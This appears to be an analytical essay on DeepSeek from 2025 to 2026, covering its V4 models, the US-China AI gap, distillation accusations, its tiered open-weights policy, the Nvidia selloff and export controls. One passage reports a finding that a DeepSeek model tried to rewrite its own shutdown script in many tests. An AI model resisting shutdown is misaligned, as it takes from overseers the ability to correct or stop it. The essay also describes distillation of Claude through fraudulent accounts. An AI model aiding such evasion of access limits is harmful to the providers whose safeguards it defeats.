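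V4, DeepSeek's first model with a new architecture since R1, arrived in April 2026, fifteen months later. According to 36Kr's unnamed sources, DeepSeek had a "relatively serious" training failure in mid-2025 while adapting to different chips, and its staff disagreed about the direction of training. It also lost important researchers to competitors. The delay fits Mowshowitz's prediction about compute, but it doesn't show how much a shortage of chips mattered, because some of the trouble came from moving to Huawei's chips, reportedly at Beijing's direction, and some from the company's own management.

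V4-Pro, the larger version, has 1.6 trillion parameters and can take in a million tokens at once. DeepSeek's paper puts it "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the best models. The gap felt larger to ChinaTalk, and McGuire considers it consistent with estimates of a seven-month American lead. Two other Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Zhipu's GLM 5.1, performed about as well as V4 on most public tests, according to McGuire, so by then DeepSeek was no longer a good proxy for China as a whole.

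### How large is the gap now?

By one measure, the gap between Chinese and American AI models narrowed quickly during 2026. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence figures that put the best Chinese models 9% behind the American ones in May and 6% behind in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, reports that the same analysts put the gap at about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. It also cites Stanford's AI Index, which had found a gap of only 2.7% in March, two months before Bloomberg Intelligence's 9%, so the two sources are evidently measuring different things.

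Estimates of China's lag in months vary just as much. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now two to three months behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, warns that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

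A model can score almost as well as another and still be months behind it. On the hardest level of a mathematics test called MATH, R1-0528 scored 97% and OpenAI's o3 scored 98%, but Wildeford put DeepSeek four months behind on that test. He put it eleven months behind on software repair, where scores could differ much more. Published comparisons also leave out any model that a company keeps for its own use.

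The gap in months is therefore the better measure, and it supports Mowshowitz's view that the American lead was real but modest. It fits less well with the idea that a shortage of compute would make China fall steadily further behind. ChinaTalk predicted that in April 2026, but the gap in published scores then narrowed. Saturated tests may explain some of the narrowing, and Chinese companies may also have been learning directly from American models.

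### The distillation dispute

Within days of the Wednesday post, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had broken its terms of service by training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. In *DeepSeek: Don't Panic*, Mowshowitz found the complaint funny, given how AI companies gather their own data. He accepted that DeepSeek had probably broken the terms but thought it was "almost certainly not a 'theft' in the sense that is being implied". He argued that DeepSeek had explained how it trained both V3 and R1, and that V3, the more impressive of the two, was not a distillation. When the investor Vinod Khosla said that R1 made the same mistakes as o1, Mowshowitz replied that similar training would produce similar mistakes.

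Mowshowitz had changed his mind somewhat by May 2025. Users had noticed that R1-0528 wrote less like OpenAI's GPT-4o and more like Google's Gemini, whose reasoning had been visible. The commentator Teortaxes, normally sympathetic to DeepSeek, thought the claim that the model was distilled from Gemini was sound, and Mowshowitz was inclined to believe it. He said distillation would not make the model less capable, but it would change what could be inferred from its release date. DeepSeek might be releasing models comparable to American ones from four to eight months earlier but be more than a year behind in its ability to advance the frontier.

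Anthropic made much more detailed accusations in February 2026. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* alleges that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
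| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and tool use by agents |

DeepSeek accounted for about 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges, or about 1%. Michael Horowitz, writing alongside McGuire, mistakenly attributes all 16 million to DeepSeek. Even 150,000 could be valuable, since Alex Dimakis's reasoning model had needed only 17,000 examples. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which would produce training examples of that kind. It says DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, which could supply a reward for tasks such as writing, where the R1 team had lacked a reliable one.

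Anthropic competes with these companies, campaigns for export controls, and has not published the account records behind its accusations. However, Just Security reports that OpenAI has also made accusations, telling a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access limits. Anthropic argues that people wrongly take China's fast progress as proof that export controls have failed, when that progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Its report includes no measure of how much the copied outputs improved any model, so the size of that part is unknown.

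None of this shows that DeepSeek copied o1 to make R1. Anthropic's report is about Claude and doesn't give dates for DeepSeek's activity, and OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning from users. Mowshowitz's defence of V3 and R1 as real engineering still looks sound. His broader dismissal of the accusation now looks weaker, because how far a follower could get without the leader's outputs depends on whether it has been relying on them.

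### Will DeepSeek keep publishing its weights?

An interviewer asked Liang whether DeepSeek would eventually stop publishing its models, as OpenAI had. "We will not change to closed source," he replied, adding that it was more important to have a strong technical ecosystem first. Because of the word "first", Mowshowitz read the answer as "actually a maybe." He thought Liang valued openness as a way to attract talent and build an ecosystem, and might want to protect DeepSeek's advantage once he had one.

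That relies heavily on one word. Mowshowitz used R1 to check the Chinese original. According to its output, 先 (*xiān*) can mean either "first" or "prioritise", and the statement leaned towards a permanent commitment. His better argument is that people who do something for practical reasons tend to stop when those reasons change.

So far DeepSeek has kept its word. It released V4 in April 2026 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, and published the weights of an August update, V4-Pro-0813. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026), a round-up of open models, includes a version of V4.1 Flash from October. Meanwhile, some other Chinese developers were moving away from openness. But Zhang Jingwei (2026), writing for TMTPost, reports that DeepSeek has raised 105.5 billion yuan in a round led by Tencent and the battery maker CATL, and outside investors may want more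 protection for what they have paid for.

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy that makes its promise explicitly conditional. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes three tiers, which DeepSeek assigns separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control:

- **L1:** The model is weaker than the best open model in that area. DeepSeek can publish the weights after an ordinary safety assessment.
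- **L2:** The model at least equals the best open model but not the best closed ones. DeepSeek must analyse how close it comes to the company's red lines, reduce the risks and get approval from an ethics committee.
- **L3:** The model at least equals the best closed models. DeepSeek can publish the weights only if it documents a sufficient margin of safety, again with the committee's approval.

DeepSeek will also test models without the filters used in its online service, which are not included with downloaded weights. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the filters and 12% with them. The policy relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, and DeepSeek has not committed to publishing its full analysis of the most capable models.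 Outsiders may therefore find it hard to tell whether a decision was made for safety or profit.

The policy restates DeepSeek's commitment to open weights but allows it to withhold a model. DeepSeek gives safety as the reason for doing so, whereas Mowshowitz had expected a commercial motive. The strictest tier applies only to a model that matches the best closed models in a dangerous area, so DeepSeek's commitment would be tested most if it caught up with them.

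## Were investors and governments right to react as they did?

Nvidia's shares fell 16.91% on Monday 27 January 2025 and rose 8.8% on Tuesday. "DeepSeek: Lemon, It's Wednesday" says they regained half the loss, but the figure was about 43%, because Tuesday's rise started from a lower price. Shares worth 100 on Friday were worth 83.1 on Monday evening and 90.4 on Tuesday, a gain of 7.3 after a loss of 16.9.

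Monday's fall wiped about $600 billion off Nvidia's market value, according to Siegler (2026) in *DeepSought*. Nusca (2025) reported in Fortune that no company in US history had lost so much in a day. The record is in dollars, so it partly reflects how valuable Nvidia already was.

Investors were oddly slow to react to DeepSeek. They hardly responded when it released V3 in December or R1 on 20 January. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) dates the main price moves to 24–27 January, after download figures and outside analyses had circulated. DeepSeek's app had just become the most popular free app in Apple's US store, but R1 itself had not changed since its release.

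### Cheaper AI and the demand for chips

Many investors who sold reasoned that if a leading model needed few chips, AI companies would buy fewer. Mowshowitz expected them to buy more, as did Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, who cited the Jevons paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines increased the use of coal, because people found so many new uses for the cheaper power.

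The effect isn't automatic. Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* explains that it occurs only when demand responds strongly to price. Suppose that each chip can do e times as much work, that the price of AI falls by the same factor, and that each 1% cut in price raises use by about ε%. Then

chips needed afterwards ÷ chips needed before = e^(ε − 1)

After a tenfold gain in efficiency, companies need about 3.2 times as many chips if ε is 1.5, but about a third as many if ε is 0.5.

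Nobody knew ε in January 2025. A sceptical article that yesman reposted on the forum Lemmy cited census figures that only 5% of American firms used AI and 7% planned to. It argued that coal had driven the whole industrial economy and AI did not. This fairly described AI's importance at the time, but it is little evidence about ε, since firms may have been waiting for something better or cheaper.

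Amodei made a similar argument about training. He wrote that when a given level of ability becomes cheaper to reach, companies put the savings into smarter models and end up spending more. He called the fall in Nvidia's share price "baffling". Mowshowitz thought Nvidia could sell every chip it made regardless. This makes the Jevons argument less decisive, because a company that has already sold out gains from extra demand only if it can raise its prices or output.

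The Wednesday post also argues that it seems perverse to sell Nvidia on news of AI progress, since investors would presumably also have sold on the opposite news, that AI was "hitting a wall". But investors thought they had learned that a good model needs fewer chips, and a stall in progress isn't really the opposite of that. Nvidia does best if AI keeps improving and the improvement takes enormous numbers of chips, so an investor could consistently sell both on news that AI had stalled and on news that it needed fewer chips.

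### Reasons to sell

Roon, a pseudonymous commentator on AI, offered two plausible explanations for the fall. DeepSeek's success might lead the US government to tighten restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales, and a strong free model might make it harder for several American AI labs to raise money. Roon thought the only explanation that made no sense was a drop in demand for compute.

Nvidia might also face stronger competitors. Alex Cheema pointed out that running R1 takes a great deal of memory, which cost $312.50 per gigabyte on an Nvidia H100 and $26 on an Apple M2 Ultra. However, the speed at which a chip can read its memory also matters, and Apple's price advantage there was much smaller. By Cheema's figures, each terabyte per second cost about $8,300 on the H100 and $6,250 on the M2 Ultra. Later that week, Mowshowitz accepted that investors might be overestimating Nvidia's protection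 from competitors, but he did not accept that the industry had bought far too many chips.

In *DeepSeek FAQ*, Ben Thompson (2025), who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, was optimistic about Nvidia's long-run prospects and suggested that investors were still absorbing a short-run shock. Mowshowitz objected that share prices should already reflect the long run, because investors who could foresee a recovery next week would buy today and raise the price now.

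Mowshowitz, writing on the Monday, attributed the fall in Nvidia's shares mostly to mood. He thought people had bought them partly because the price was rising and they feared missing out, and DeepSeek had damaged that enthusiasm. Some had also bought with borrowed money. If an investor puts up 100, borrows 100 and buys 200 worth of shares, a 17% fall costs 34, about a third of the original stake. The lender may then demand more cash or sell the shares, and those sales push the price down further. Mowshowitz disclosed that he had bought more Nvidia shares that day, so he had a financial interest in the argument.

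### What the pattern of losses suggests

If investors had simply lost faith in American technology, shares in most large technology companies should have fallen. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compares the reactions to R1 and Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. Both models came close to the best of their time, but Moonshot charged far more than DeepSeek had.

| | R1 (24–27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
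|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| SOX index of chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer | not yet listed | −35.1% |

In January 2025 investors mainly sold shares in companies that supply computing power. *AI Stock Rout* (Hansen and Alpert, 2025) reports that utilities fell too, which is consistent with investors expecting data centres to need less electricity. In July 2026 the heaviest losses in Taboga's comparison were among Chinese developers competing directly with Moonshot. Taboga warns that other news affected both periods, including earnings reports and, in 2026, renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. He does not try to remove the effects of this news.

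Zhao (2025), in the preliminary paper *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, adjusts for general market movements. From 21 to 28 January, AI providers and their hardware suppliers returned 4.6% less than those movements would predict. Among other American companies, those that had talked most about generative AI gained 1.2% relative to those that had talked about it least. The gains were larger at companies that were short of money or had secrets to protect, which stood to benefit most from a free model they could run themselves. Investors were responding sensibly to cheaper AI, which helps the companies that buy it and may hurt those that sell it, though mood and forced selling may still have made Nvidia's fall much too large.

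### Did traders know about the tariffs?

Late on Monday, after Nvidia's fall, President Trump threatened tariffs of up to 100% on chips from Taiwan, where TSMC makes Nvidia's chips. Some people suspected that traders with political connections had known about the threat in advance and that DeepSeek was just a convenient explanation for the fall. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, believed this and said that those who had bought Nvidia because the DeepSeek explanation made no sense had been "cheated by insider counterparties with political access". He wrote that the Securities and Exchange Commission had no reason to exist if it couldn't find the culprits behind a $400 billion move.

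Mowshowitz was "rather confident" that insider trading on Trump's threat explained little or none of the fall. Trump had already raised the idea on Joe Rogan's podcast, so investors partly knew of it. The threat was probably a bluff and could hardly justify a 17% loss. Nvidia's shares also didn't move when the threat became public, and they rose the next day.

The lack of movement is weak evidence, because it also fits Yudkowsky's theory, in which insiders would already have pushed the price down. The rebound is harder to reconcile with a serious threat to Nvidia's business. Shares in TSMC, the company most obviously exposed to a tariff on Taiwanese chips, fell about 13% on Monday, less than Nvidia's. None of this rules out some insider trading, but DeepSeek better explains the breadth of the losses.

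Mowshowitz called the threatened chip tariffs "completely insane", particularly because Washington was also restricting exports to keep advanced chips at home. He expected Trump to accept a minor concession, probably more TSMC factories in America, and declare victory. In March 2025 TSMC announced another $100 billion of investment in Arizona, and in April the administration exempted semiconductors from its general tariffs. Mowshowitz was largely right, although in January 2026 the administration did impose a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips, with an exemption for American data centres.

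### What Nvidia's later growth proves

As demand for its chips grew, Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later, according to Taboga. Xinhua (November 2026), in "Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth", put the latest quarter at $115.8 billion. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, weekly use rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. The share held by the four leading American developers' closed models fell from 64% to 23%, but use of those models still grew nearly fortyfold.

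Taboga calls this "Jevons paradox in practice". The figures refute the prediction that cheaper models would make demand for chips collapse, but they don't isolate the effect of price, because models also became much more capable over the same period and began to use more tokens per task.

The share price recovered more slowly than demand grew. Siegler says it had largely bounced back within a couple of weeks but remained depressed until the summer. A year after the fall, The Washington Post's *Nvidia's rally shows DeepSeek fears were unfounded a year later* reported a gain of 58% since the selloff. That figure is measured from Monday's low. Measured from the price before the fall, the gain for existing shareholders was about 31% (0.831 × 1.58 = 1.31).

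A share price averages over many possible futures, so Nvidia's later success doesn't prove that the one-day fall was irrational. Suppose its shares would be worth 110 if the boom continued and 30 if there were a glut of chips. With a 12.5% chance of a glut, they are worth 100. If R1 raised that chance to 34%, they should fall to about 83, even though the boom remains more likely. The fall was reasonable if R1 justified so large a change in the odds, given what people knew that Monday.

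DeepSeek's release probably didn't justify the selloff. DeepSeek had published its methods and costs weeks earlier, and much of the alarm came from misreading the cost figure. Confino (2025), in *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff*, found people on Wall Street calling the reaction "overdone" the next day, so this judgment isn't only hindsight. Some decline was still defensible because the political risk was real. Washington later blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, much as Roon had suggested it might. Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* reports that DeepSeek's success had made Chinese demand for that chip soar, an example of the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency raises demand.

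### The two policy errors

Mowshowitz worried more about governments than about investors. He feared that the US government would panic and race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most of what people can) without a plan for keeping humans in control. He compared this to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. He also feared that the United States would instead drop its export controls or accept that its most powerful models should be open, and so lose both its advantage over China and any collective control of AI.

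Signs of a race appeared within days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would bring forward some releases, which Mowshowitz took to mean going faster with fewer precautions. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to rescind Biden's executive order. Sacks claimed the order had "hamstrung" American companies while China did nothing similar. Mowshowitz thought Sacks was badly confused about both countries' rules. Mowshowitz had a point about China, which already required public AI services to pass a security assessment. R1's success is not evidence that the order's reporting rules had slowed American companies.

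Thompson wanted the United States to compete by innovating, with almost no regulation. *The Chip Ban Is Economic Warfare* quotes him objecting to a country competing through "the denial of innovation in the past". Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) adds that broad controls cost American companies sales and may speed up Chinese innovation. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya proposed a compromise in which the United States would sell China chips for running models but not for training them.

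Mowshowitz noted that Palihapitiya had admitted a conflict of interest, and doubted that using chips to train models could be kept separate from using them to run models. R1's training supports that doubt, because much of its reinforcement learning consisted of running the model to produce answers. A chip that is good at running models therefore also helps to train reasoning models.

Supporters of open models thought DeepSeek had shown the benefits of sharing research. Mowshowitz replied that it had shown "nothing of the kind," because DeepSeek had copied American ideas, added its own, and given the results to its competitors. Here he overlooks a benefit in Zhao's findings, which show that investors expected ordinary companies to gain from a capable model they could run privately. Mowshowitz's main objection is about the danger from future AI itself. He argues that if AI becomes more capable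 than people, giving everyone a copy makes it impossible for humans to control it together. Thompson is more worried about the people who control AI, and thinks spreading it widely prevents the wrong people from having too much power.

### Amodei's case for controls and a lead

Amodei and Mowshowitz both supported export controls, for different reasons. Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. He argued that China could smuggle tens of thousands of chips but not millions, because it could easily hide $1 billion of trade but not $100 billion. If China did get millions, both it and the United States would have such AI, and China might pull ahead by devoting more of its resources to military uses. If it didn't, the United States and its allies would lead alone for a time, and might make that lead last because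 AI can help build better AI.

Mowshowitz considered this last step a call to race towards self-improving systems, and found it alarming coming from the head of a company founded to make AI safe. The podcaster Nathan Labenz counted 24 uses of the word "control" in the essay, all referring to export controls, and none of "safety" or "alignment". The omission leaves a gap in Amodei's argument, because a lead is useful for safety only if the leader uses some of it to be careful, and he describes using it to get further ahead. It doesn't show that he had stopped caring about safety, since the essay is about trade policy.

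### Restricting a model that is already open

Nobody can withdraw published weights, but Mowshowitz argued that banning their use could still have large effects. He didn't want a ban at the time. He quoted a commentator named Gabriel, who said that if hosting a 70-billion-parameter model became illegal, almost all individuals would stop, along with companies, research laboratories and cloud providers.

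Mowshowitz agreed that a ban would have a large effect but said it wouldn't stop determined people, or a model capable enough to evade human control. Governments would then need measures like those they use against murder or terrorism, and he warned that people would hate such measures. A ban is therefore better at preventing casual and commercial use than deliberate misuse by a few people, which is the main reason to fear a dangerous open model.

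Restrictions would also cost businesses more now that more of them rely on open models. Taboga cites Lindy, a start-up that reportedly saved several million dollars by moving all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek. In 2026, after reports that the Trump administration was again considering a ban on Chinese models, more than 200 organisations signed an open letter supporting open weights, according to Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*. The signatories included OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic, which instead proposed export controls, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model before release, without a ban on open weights.

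In July 2026, Thompson also argued that restrictions on what Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models would do in cybersecurity had left American companies dependent on Chinese models for their defence (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Words of wisdom on Chinese AI and our responses*, 2026). He wanted those restrictions loosened and American developers of open models put on an equal footing with Chinese ones. Loosening the restrictions would help attackers as well as defenders, but his example shows that safety rules for closed models can push users towards open ones.

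### What governments and DeepSeek did next

On the day of the crash, Mowshowitz thought Trump was unlikely to respond by selling China more chips, and at first he was right. The administration blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025, as Amodei had urged, but reversed the decision that summer. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the reversal to personal lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who argued that it was better for China to depend on American designs. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, in return for 25% of the revenue. In January 2026 Siegler wrote that the two governments were still going back and forth over which chips Nvidia could sell there. The newer Blackwell chips remained banned that spring.

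By the time of the Wednesday post, DeepSeek had made one safety commitment, a pledge organised by CAICT, a Chinese government-backed institute. The pledge, which wasn't legally binding, was to set up safety oversight, test its models, and research and publish on risks including loss of control. Mowshowitz called it the first positive sign from DeepSeek on safety, but said that even full compliance wouldn't be remotely enough. A week later, in Schneider (2025), *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Amodei discussed how readily DeepSeek generated information about bioweapons. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 goes well beyond the pledge, although DeepSeek still judges its own compliance.

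Mowshowitz also took the pledge as evidence that China and the United States could reach agreements on AI, and had long urged the US to seek them. In September 2026 the US announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions", September 2026). An incident channel can keep an accident from becoming a confrontation, but it doesn't require either country to slow AI development.
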